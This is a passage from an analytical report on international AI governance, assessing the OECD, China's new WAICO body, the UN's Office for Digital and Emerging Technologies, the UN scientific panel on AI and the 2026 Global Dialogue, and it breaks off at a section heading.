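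The reports may have helped some companies organize themselves, but nobody has shown that they made a model safer. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) notes that companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This suggests that companies adopted some of the practices in their voluntary reports because of binding law. Governments could eventually make some of this reporting compulsory, as the EU did with the kind of reporting that GRI promotes. As a milder first step, Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider the reports when buying AI systems.

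### Did AI governance gather around the OECD?

Schmitt made the best-known case that the OECD is central to AI governance. He sorted the main international AI initiatives by whether states or other actors led them and whether they used existing institutions or created new ones, and found that most used existing ones. He concluded that AI governance was still fragmented but was starting to consolidate around the OECD, because others relied on its expertise and adopted its norms.

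Schmitt's evidence was mostly about connections between organizations. The G20 had taken up the OECD's principles, several non-members had signed them, and GPAI had adopted them and placed its secretariat at the OECD. The OECD also worked closely with the European Commission, the UN and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. This is good evidence that the OECD was focal, but it provides little information about whether the OECD changed anyone's conduct, because he deliberately did not examine the content of the initiatives.

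Some later events support him. GPAI merged into the OECD, and the G7 gave the OECD its reporting framework to run. In July 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI cited the OECD's observatory and incident monitor in its preliminary report.

Binding rules have developed outside the OECD. Schmitt thought a binding agreement at the Council of Europe was unlikely, yet the Council completed a convention in 2024. The EU enforces its AI Act itself. These bodies may use the OECD's vocabulary, but they do not need its approval for how they use it.

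China has also created a rival centre. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

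In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) predicted a second pole of this kind shortly before WAICO was founded. They coded 15 AI bodies and agreements by who may join and what each emphasizes. The OECD and most other Western-led bodies restricted membership and focused on rights and safety, while WAICO's proposed design opened membership to any state and focused on sovereignty and development. The method probably exaggerates a real contrast. They chose cases to represent the main blocs, and they judged WAICO by its founding promises because it had no record yet.

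Several countries evidently see no need to choose between the OECD and WAICO. Brazil follows the OECD principles, belongs to GPAI and helped found WAICO. Indonesia also helped found WAICO and is applying to join the OECD. Schmitt's claim still holds for definitions and policy comparison, especially among rich democracies, but it no longer describes AI governance as a whole. If WAICO has money to spend on training and computing, it could draw developing countries further away from the OECD.

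### The countries outside, and the UN

The main objection to the OECD as a lead organization is that most countries do not belong to it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico as the OECD's members from what some scholars call the Global Majority. Other countries, such as Argentina, Egypt and Uruguay, have adopted its AI principles without joining. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* reports that Saudi Arabia is one of ten such countries.

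This makes the OECD more open than its membership suggests, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its AI commitments as relatively easy for like-minded outsiders to join. But countries that sign later accept a text that others wrote, and willing outsiders can also be excluded. The G7's "Friends Group" includes 57 countries that support the Hiroshima process, yet organizations from 13 of them, including Kenya, Nigeria, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, cannot use the reporting framework because their governments lack the required affiliations. Chinese developers cannot report either, because China is not a member of the OECD or GPAI and has not adopted the OECD's Recommendation.

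Defenders reply that a small, like-minded group can act quickly. The OECD did finish its principles in a year, but UNESCO, a UN agency open to all states, adopted its own non-binding recommendation on AI ethics only about two years later, in 2021. A small membership probably matters more for detailed technical work or anything involving confidential information.

The OECD has long proposed a division of labour with the UN. In its comments to a UN advisory body, the OECD (2024) credited the UN with expertise in human rights law and in helping countries build capacity, and described its own role as expert analysis and work with business. It went through 15 possible functions of global AI governance and listed what it was already doing for nearly all of them. Its offers included adding more UN members to its policy database, giving the UN a seat in an expert group and developing the next version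 of the incident monitor together.

The OECD was more guarded in its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. The OECD (2026) asked the Dialogue to avoid duplicating existing work, draw on OECD definitions and data, and connect and amplify others' efforts. On this view, the Dialogue's value lies in bringing existing frameworks to a wider audience.

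A second incident database or a second definition of AI is worth avoiding, but the proposal would also preserve the OECD's position, and it mainly offers countries outside the OECD the chance to use frameworks they did not write. According to the submission, these countries should participate meaningfully, and the OECD is developing a policy toolkit with governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The arrangement would be more equal if the Dialogue could send definitions back for revision. This would not be hard, since the OECD has already changed its definition once.

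### The OECD's answers to the five questions

The OECD is the main organization countries turn to for definitions and for comparisons of national policies. Countries that want a universal forum can now use the UN or WAICO, and testing advanced models is mostly the job of national AI institutes.

The OECD has many willing partners among officials and outside experts, and their work has been good enough for others to adopt. However, the Hiroshima framework lacks an intermediary that can check companies' reports. Friends Group governments and a group of 27 partner organizations help recruit participants, which is easier than checking reports. A national AI institute that had tested a company's model could judge much better whether the company's report was accurate.

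The OECD can offer data, guidance, publicity and a place in the discussion. It has little money to give away, but its members pay regular dues, which GPAI's members did not. This steady funding probably explains much of the OECD's success, because experts could rely on it to still exist when they finished their work.

Much of what the OECD offers cannot be withheld, because anyone can copy a published definition or consult a public database. The OECD could refuse to recognize companies whose Hiroshima reports are empty, but it has chosen to publish whatever they send. Setting minimum standards for recognition would give it some leverage but could drive participants away.

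So far the OECD has not asked anyone to accept a serious loss. Governments interpret the principles for themselves, and companies decide what to disclose. A framework that required developers to name their most serious risks and publish failed tests would be far more informative. But some of the developers whose answers mattered most would probably stop reporting, just as American banks left the net-zero alliances when membership became a disadvantage.

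## Proposals for a coordinating AI office, and what the UN created

The OECD coordinates AI policy mainly among like-minded countries. Some scholars and UN advisers have proposed a small body with a wider reach that would do little more than connect the organizations already working on AI. In September 2024, a group of experts recommended such an office to the UN. Governments created an office a few months later, but it deals with all digital technology, started with six posts in the UN's regular budget and has no authority over other bodies.

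### Two earlier designs

Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed "governance coordinating committees" in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015). They argued that technologies such as AI and synthetic biology develop faster than laws, and that agencies, companies and professional bodies were filling the gap with a confusing mixture of codes and guidelines. A committee for each technology would track these efforts, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems and bring together people who could solve them. It would leave rulemaking to existing bodies. Officials, companies, campaign groups and researchers would take part.

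Marchant and Wallach left open who would pay for a committee and whom it would answer to. Industry has ample money but also a stake in the outcome. If one government paid, others might see the committee as its instrument. This became a bigger problem when Marchant and Wallach later extended the idea from national to international governance. A new committee would also have little to offer apart from its reputation, which it would first have to build.

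In a 2020 policy brief, Thorsten Jelinek, Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed a G20 committee to plan and coordinate how countries reduce the risks of AI. They chose the G20 because it includes the largest economies and brings their leaders together, which had also helped the FSB. G20 governments would have set up the committee and presumably paid for it, since the G20 has no budget. The G20 does not appear to have acted on the proposal. It had created the FSB in 2009 just after banks collapsed, but in 2020 its leaders were dealing with a pandemic and faced no AI crisis.

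### The three gaps

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity and included executives from OpenAI and Sony as well as academics and politicians. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found a "global governance deficit" made up of gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

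To measure representation, the Advisory Body checked which countries had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD and G20 principles and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. The G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries had taken part in none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

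Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings commentary on a leaked draft, was unimpressed by this count. He thought it natural for the countries where AI has advanced the most to move first, and noted that the G7 invites other leaders to its summits. The count does exaggerate the exclusion, because it leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. But guests at a G7 summit have much less say than members, so Kerry's reply only partly answers the concern about exclusion.

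The coordination gap exists between initiatives, which could divide the world into incompatible sets of rules, and inside the UN, where many agencies each deal with only part of AI. Kerry saw the overlap between initiatives as a strength, because a network with several centres can keep working when one of them fails. The implementation gap, between what governments promise and what happens, is widest in poor countries that lack skilled people, data and computing power. The Advisory Body noted that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models.

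The Advisory Body's seven recommendations were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office to support the rest.

### The AI office as proposed

The office would be part of the UN Secretariat and report directly to the Secretary-General. The Advisory Body chose this position so that the office could work with every part of the UN without belonging to any one agency. The office would support the panel and the dialogue, help start the other schemes, keep in touch with companies and campaign groups, and advise the Secretary-General. It would deal only with civilian uses of AI.

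The Advisory Body called the office small and agile but did not specify its headcount or budget. Agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO would lend some of the staff. A shared office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each scheme, and it could use the UN's existing funding and administrative arrangements. The Advisory Body also wanted something the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

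The small office would have many tasks in its first year. Staff would help the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE set up the standards exchange, survey AI policy around the world and classify risks. They would also report to governments every quarter and design the global fund, which was to pay for its first projects within six months of starting. An early priority for the policy dialogue was to describe the risk thresholds and safety frameworks that different countries use.

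The office would have led a steering committee jointly with the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and others, but it would not have commanded the UN's agencies. The committee would have reviewed progress every three months. The Advisory Body described the wider arrangement as "soft coordination" within a regime complex, which is close to the language of orchestration.

National AI institutes had a much smaller role in the plan. The Advisory Body cited the dedicated institutes and offices of Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU as a reason for the UN to have an office too. It also listed national initiatives among the many things the UN would connect. But it did not give the office a specific task involving the institutes, such as comparing their test methods, even though the institutes know far more about advanced models than the UN's staff.

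The global fund could have given the office more influence than any other part of the plan, because countries that needed the fund's computing time, data and testing tools would have had a reason to cooperate. However, a separate board was to run the fund, and the office would support it only "to the extent required". The office would have had mostly information and introductions to offer.

### Why the experts did not propose an agency

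The Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider a new international agency. The Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization.

It also doubted the usual comparisons with nuclear energy, aviation and shipping. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, states control much of what is needed to produce it, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has many more uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The international agencies for aviation and shipping rely on established networks of national regulators to apply the rules, and civilian uses in both fields are easy to separate from military ones.

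The Advisory Body said governments might need a stronger institution if AI systems became impossible to control or contain, if nobody could trace a system back to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". It also warned that waiting for such a threat to appear could leave it too late to respond. But a small office without access to companies' models would probably not be the first to see the signs. To address this, the Advisory Body proposed that scientists monitor developments and that governments, over time, share information about serious incidents.

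### What governments kept

On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body had published its final report only that month, so governments did not work through its recommendations one by one, but drafts of the Compact already contained many of the same ideas.

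Governments kept the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, though the dialogue now meets once a year instead of twice. Instead of the global fund, they requested a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI training and equipment in poorer countries. That report, the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), came out in July 2025. The closest equivalent to the data framework is a working group on data governance, which UNCTAD supports and which has until 2027 to report.

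The Compact kept the idea of an AI office in a different form. According to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, the Compact requested a proposal for an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms". The office would take over the staff and activities of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, a post Guterres first filled in 2021.

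The changes had several causes. In mid-2024, the chairs put a draft of the Compact through a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless someone objects. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and European governments objected, partly because of the draft's proposals on AI. Kerry noted that many other governments cared more about getting access to AI than about managing its risks. When the UN consulted governments about the new office, they asked for a name and mandate that could cover later technologies, so the proposed AI office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

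Money was the other obstacle. The Secretary-General asked for about $2.7 million for ODET in 2025. This would have paid for ten new posts and moved six existing ones from donor funding to the regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which vets UN spending, advised against all ten new posts in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). It wanted the UN's existing coordination groups fully mapped first, to avoid duplication. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, governments followed this advice in December 2024, and ODET opened on 1 January 2025.

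### What the new office can do

ODET's staff advise UN leaders on technology, represent the UN's digital work to governments and companies, organize policy discussions, coordinate UN agencies and support the Compact. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Who we are* lists AI and quantum technologies among the office's subjects, and New York, Geneva and Valencia as its locations. ODET also helps run the scientific panel and the dialogue, both of which the UN General Assembly (2025) limited to non-military uses of AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that governments asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", so ODET got a large new job without a promise of more money.

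The UN's regular budget gave ODET $1.62 million and six posts in 2025. For 2026, the Secretary-General first proposed $1.9 million and nine posts, then cut this to $1.61 million and eight posts after a UN-wide savings drive, according to United Nations budget tables from September 2025. The budget governments approved in December largely followed his cuts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts*. If they left ODET's line unchanged, it receives about one dollar in every 2,000 of the regular budget.

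The Envoy's office also received about $5 million in donations between January 2021 and November 2024, or some $1.3 million a year. If donors have kept giving at that rate, ODET has a total of roughly $3 million a year for all its work, well below the minimum Brookings recommended for a new AI institution.

With these means, ODET can organize meetings, brief officials, find out who is doing what and give small countries a starting point. The budget committee learned that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". It cannot test a model, demand information from a company or tell a UN agency to drop a project.

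ODET also depends heavily on the Secretary-General, whose standing is the main reason to listen to such a small office. Guterres has spoken often about AI, but his term is ending. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say his departure comes at a critical moment for AI governance. A successor with other priorities could make ODET much less influential without changing its mandate.

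### How UN agencies coordinate among themselves

The UN had several coordinating bodies before ODET. The heads of its agencies, funds and programmes have met as a board since 1946, and a committee of senior staff handles programme questions for them. A group on the information society has 39 member agencies, and a task team on science and technology has 47.

The UN has had an Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence since 2020. Members and observers of the programme committee can join if they work on AI. The ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat and fund it with voluntary contributions. The group is meant to combine the UN's technical and ethical work on AI, and the ITU is the obvious leader for the technical work and UNESCO for the ethical work.

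The budget committee was told that none of these groups had a broad enough mandate to coordinate the Compact or to represent the UN on it. That may be true, but organizations that find their coordination inadequate usually add another coordinator. There is a lot to coordinate. In 2021, the Envoy's office and the UN's economic department surveyed more than 40 UN bodies about their digital work and received over 500 submissions.

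Like UNEP, ODET has a mandate to coordinate agencies that are older than it is and have their own governing bodies. ODET has the advantage of reporting to the Secretary-General, who chairs the board of agency heads, but it is far smaller than UNEP. Agencies can easily cooperate with ODET by sharing information and sending someone to meetings. They have much less reason to give up a project that is similar to another agency's, since each agency needs projects to attract donors.

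### Power grab or empty office?

Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, sharply criticized the UN's plans in mid-2024. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, she said the leaked draft smelled of a "backroom UN power grab". She objected to the number of new bodies and to having an office in New York manage them. She also complained that the main proposals had appeared in the draft Compact while the Advisory Body was still debating them, and that the Body had ignored most of the feedback it received. Her underlying fear was that authoritarian governments would use the UN to control AI, as some had tried to do with the internet at an ITU conference in Dubai.

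Governments decided what ODET could do and how many people it could employ, and they refused every new post in its first year, so the result does not look like a power grab. The office is small enough that Alexander's warning now seems overblown, but the warning may have helped keep it small, since several governments had raised similar objections before they set these limits.

Her complaint about the process is harder to dismiss. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 detailed discussions with over 500 experts, but these figures don't show whether it took their views into account. She preferred to leave AI to the UN's specialized agencies, which she considered more open than headquarters, but her own example of authoritarian pressure took place at one of those agencies, the ITU.

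Kerry was more sympathetic, accepting that an AI office might make sense for aligning UN bodies and reaching groups outside the UN, provided it was "a facilitator rather than a policymaker". He opposed giving the UN a large role in safety standards or in aligning national laws, because 193 governments with different interests would be slow and divided. He wanted the UN to concentrate on spreading the benefits of AI, where its broad membership is an advantage.

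Kerry got the facilitator he wanted, but not the focus on development. Poorer countries had the most to gain from the global fund and the training centres, but governments replaced the fund with a report on voluntary financing. Kerry had doubts about the fund because it would also have paid for safety tools. Still, it is difficult to see how the UN could expand access to computing power with almost no money for it.

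By September 2025, concern had shifted from UN AI bodies having too much power to their having too little. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the new bodies mostly powerless. It also reported that ODET, as their secretariat, would apparently rely on voluntary funding, including from technology companies. Some experts, it said, feared for ODET's independence. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* called for clear rules on whose money ODET may accept.

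The Envoy's office had not taken money directly from any technology company. The EU was its largest donor, with $1.8 million, followed by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with $1.5 million. Governments, other UN bodies and the Gates Foundation gave most of the rest. Reliance on two donors for about two-thirds of the money was therefore a greater danger than corporate capture. That could change if ODET needs more money and governments will not provide it. Governments have asked for the names of donors to the panel and dialogue to be published. Doing the same for ODET would help outsiders notice conflicts of interest, but would not make up for the loss of a large donor.

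Chatham House nonetheless defended the effort, arguing that imperfect cooperation is better than none. That is a reasonable defence of a forum where every country can speak, but a weaker one of ODET's coordinating role, because the UN agencies already had a working group on AI and would have kept it without ODET.

### The five questions and the UN office

ODET is officially the UN's focal point for digital issues, but that title alone does not make it focal in the sense used in orchestration theory. Small delegations may well go to it first because they cannot follow a dozen agencies, but governments that want a definition of AI are more likely to consult the OECD. Inside the UN, the ITU and UNESCO led the work on AI before ODET existed.

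ODET's potential intermediaries are mostly capable. The ITU writes standards, UNESCO helps countries assess their readiness for AI, and other agencies have staff in poor countries. Their willingness to work with ODET depends on whether it brings them attention and partners or competes with them for donors. The national AI institutes would be the most capable intermediaries for the safety of advanced models, but ODET has no formal role in coordinating them.

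ODET can offer introductions, information and access to the Secretary-General. These could be valuable to a small agency or a government with no AI specialists, but would be of little use to a leading developer or a well-funded national institute. The proposed global fund would have added material support.

ODET can withhold very little, because its job is to include everyone. If it shut out the ITU or an uncooperative government, it would be failing at its mandate. It could decline to feature a weak project at its events, but even that would be delicate, because it needs goodwill from agencies and voluntary funding from governments.

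So far ODET has asked its partners for time and information, which are easy for them to give. It would be harder to get cooperation on the Advisory Body's early priority, comparing countries' risk thresholds. A government whose thresholds looked lax would face pressure to tighten them on its own companies, and ODET has nothing to offer in return.

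## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

ODET has little influence of its own, but it helps run two newer UN bodies that could have more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who report on AI every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual two-day meeting open to every UN member state. Neither can give orders, but in principle they could share the role of lead organization. The panel could identify what governments most need to know about AI, and the Dialogue could ask national institutes and standards bodies to find it out. The areas of agreement from the first Dialogue, in July 2026, include no such request.

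### What governments created and what they held back

Governments decided in September 2024 to set up both bodies but took another 11 months to settle the terms. The UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel summarizes and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular topics. Its reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what research has found about a safeguard but not that they should require it. The resolution gives the panel no right to information from companies or governments and does not ask it to run tests. It also excludes military AI, so a brief on chemical or biological misuse of AI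 could cover terrorists but probably not armies.

The Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not give the Dialogue a coordinating role, although AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* notes that it was described early on as a "stable home for coordinating AI governance". The Co-Chairs of the second session have the most ambitious task, which is to consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

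The resolution schedules only two sessions of the Dialogue, in 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its session beginning in September 2027, so organizations deciding whether to work with them cannot be sure that either will last.

### Choosing the scientists

The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them to the panel for three years. Governments could nominate candidates, who had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the US, China and Germany. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

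The consensus of August 2025 had broken down by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against. The US had already made its position clear in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. According to PJ Media's *The UN Wants to Control Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), a Chinese vice foreign minister responded by backing a central role for the UN, and Spain's prime minister called the UN the legitimate forum for building consensus.

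Only one country joined the US in voting no, so the vote did little harm to the panel's standing in most of the world. But the US has about three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its companies build many of the leading models. Without American support, the panel will find it harder to get information that those companies don't already publish.

Governments also have less control over the panel than over the UN's older scientific bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares it with the panels on climate change and biodiversity. Governments help choose the questions those panels examine, review their drafts and approve the summaries. This process takes the climate panel six or seven years for each cycle of reports and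 the biodiversity panel three. The AI panel has to report every year, and governments do not approve what it writes. Developing countries had wanted to give it some guidance and have more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

Annual reports make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and a government that dislikes a finding cannot delay a report. The drawback is that no government has to stand by the findings. Ministers can dismiss the AI panel's report as the opinion of 40 people, which is harder to do with a climate summary they have approved.

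It is harder to keep the panel independent of companies and of the UN itself. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of some of its best knowledge of advanced models, so disclosing conflicts is probably better than a ban. Governments also wanted the UN to provide only administrative help. According to Oweke, they did not want ODET to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on the UN agencies' working group on AI. ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway. Staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the first report, but the panel had full discretion over its content.

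### The first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) arranged its findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
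- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. The length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Good decisions depend on evidence, but governments that wait for firm evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm.

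Several of the panel's findings explain why governments might want a lead organization. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. No single country can easily fix these problems, but a body that pooled test results from several institutes could help.

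The panel said it could not establish whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth, or how AI will affect overall employment. In the US, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also noted that most evidence comes from rich countries and from English. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Ministries in poor countries need to know about such mistakes, which a report written for the leading AI powers might well have omitted.

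Because the panel did no original research, the quality of its report depends on other people's work. The report's 386 references, some of them listed more than once, include academic papers, Stanford University's annual AI Index, data from the research group Epoch AI, and developers' own safety policies. The panel also relied on OECD work, such as a review of how 23 countries deal with disinformation. The report shows signs of haste. According to one passage, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the executive summary changes the date to 1945 and drops the reference to the US. Such slips do not affect the main conclusions, though climate reviewers, who have years to check a draft, would probably have caught this one.

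*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. The panel's report still comes close to recommending policy in places. It suggests that new national and regional AI safety institutes may help countries build expertise. It also lists forums where developers, governments and scientists already meet, including an ISO and IEC committee, the IEEE, the OECD's AI partnership and the network of national institutes. The panel judged each of these forums partial and ad hoc, and called a UN platform a promising option that would complement them.

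That passage is the closest the report comes to proposing a lead organization. The passage cites no evidence that a UN platform would do better, and a panel with a UN secretariat is not the most neutral judge of that question. The idea may still be right, but governments should not treat it as a scientific finding.

### An older report with the same chair

The panel had earlier work to build on. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most advanced AI. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and early 2026 under the name *International AI Safety Report*.

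The International AI Safety Report, the older of the two projects, came from a group of countries interested in the safety of advanced AI, and concentrates on what these systems can do and what could go wrong. The UN panel also has to cover the benefits of AI, and its report discusses crop forecasts and schoolteachers as well as loss of control. Academics wrote the Safety Report without government or industry control over its content, and reviewers from companies and campaign groups commented on drafts. The General Assembly had to approve the UN panel's members, who together had to represent every region. The UN report reaches governments that never took part in the AI summits more directly, because the panel presents it to them at the Dialogue.

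Bengio leads both projects, and the UN panel cites the older report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. Tanner and colleagues summarize a closed discussion in which participants saw different forums converging in their view of AI risks, partly because the two reports cover many of the same issues. This convergence is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

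The overlap may still be useful. Specialists can assess advanced AI in depth, and the UN panel can present their results to many more governments, alongside evidence on subjects such as health and farming. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs presented the UN report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. If the panel continues this way, it will distribute other bodies' research, which requires much less money and access than producing its own.

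### The first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. That is still far more countries than take part in the OECD's or the G7's work on AI.

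Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. Delegates then discussed the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. In a final session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", governments and other participants met to reflect on how these discussions complemented each other.

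The organizers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Participants disagreed most clearly about priorities. Governments put building capacity (skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The choice of priority affects which organizations the Dialogue might enlist. National AI institutes know how to test models, but a government that wants computers and trained staff has more use for a development bank. If the Dialogue follows its member states' priorities, it may need little from the institutes.

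The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, while the EU's representative stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. The US had voted against the panel's members five months earlier, so sending someone at this level suggests that it would rather limit the UN's role than ignore the UN.

### What the Co-Chairs asked of others

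On 8 September, the Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. It is their own account and not a text that governments negotiated. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

1. AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, so countries need to weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gain access.
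2. Unequal computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit, so more investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and protecting children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives into line with each other.

The fourth area comes closest to a mandate for orchestration. Under it, many organizations would continue to govern AI, and the UN would help make their work more coherent. But none of the four areas assigns a task to a national institute, a standards body or the OECD, or sets a deadline. They allow the UN to bring these organizations together but don't specify what it should seek from them.

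The Global Dialogue on AI Governance could invite national institutes to tell the UN scientific panel which safety tests they cannot run because developers deny them access. It could also ask standards bodies to report which of their AI standards poorer countries find hardest to apply. Neither request would require new powers, and the panel's annual report would give the answers a large audience.

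Protecting children may be the best subject for a first attempt. It stood out among the themes in the summary, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. G7 leaders had made commitments on it only weeks earlier, so the UN would be working with governments that already want something done. Agreement is also easier on protecting children than on testing advanced models, because few governments would have to act against an industry they are counting on for national power.

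### Does universal membership help?

Supporters of the UN's role argue mainly from legitimacy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value the UN as the only platform where every country can help shape global governance. On this view, the UN is focal because its membership is universal, whereas most of the world will always see rules from the OECD or the G7 as somebody else's.

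The Center on International Cooperation accepts the argument but notes that the more countries take part, the harder it is to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of agreement support this, since it is difficult to imagine a government objecting to any of them. Chatham House adds that meeting only in Geneva and New York could exclude some participants because of travel costs and visa problems, so the Dialogue may be less universal in practice than in principle.

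Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Universal membership brings governments into the discussion and gives them an equal right to speak. Focality also requires the organizations that do the work to accept the UN's lead, and there is little sign that those testing models or writing standards do. Human rights are probably an exception, because even the OECD credits the UN with expertise there. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examines what the first session implies for human rights.

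Lowest-common-denominator agreement is mainly a problem for texts that governments have to approve. The panel can publish an unwelcome finding without their consent, and the Co-Chairs could write their summary without negotiating each sentence. The problem will get worse in 2027, when the Dialogue has to produce common understandings that governments accept.

An older Brookings commentary, *Should the UN govern global AI?*, proposed that the UN convene countries that smaller groups leave out and help spread access to AI. The UN would not be in control, and other efforts would continue in parallel. The Dialogue has so far followed this advice. This keeps the UN from blocking better efforts, but those efforts will not become coordinated just because their members attend the same conference.

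### From Geneva to New York

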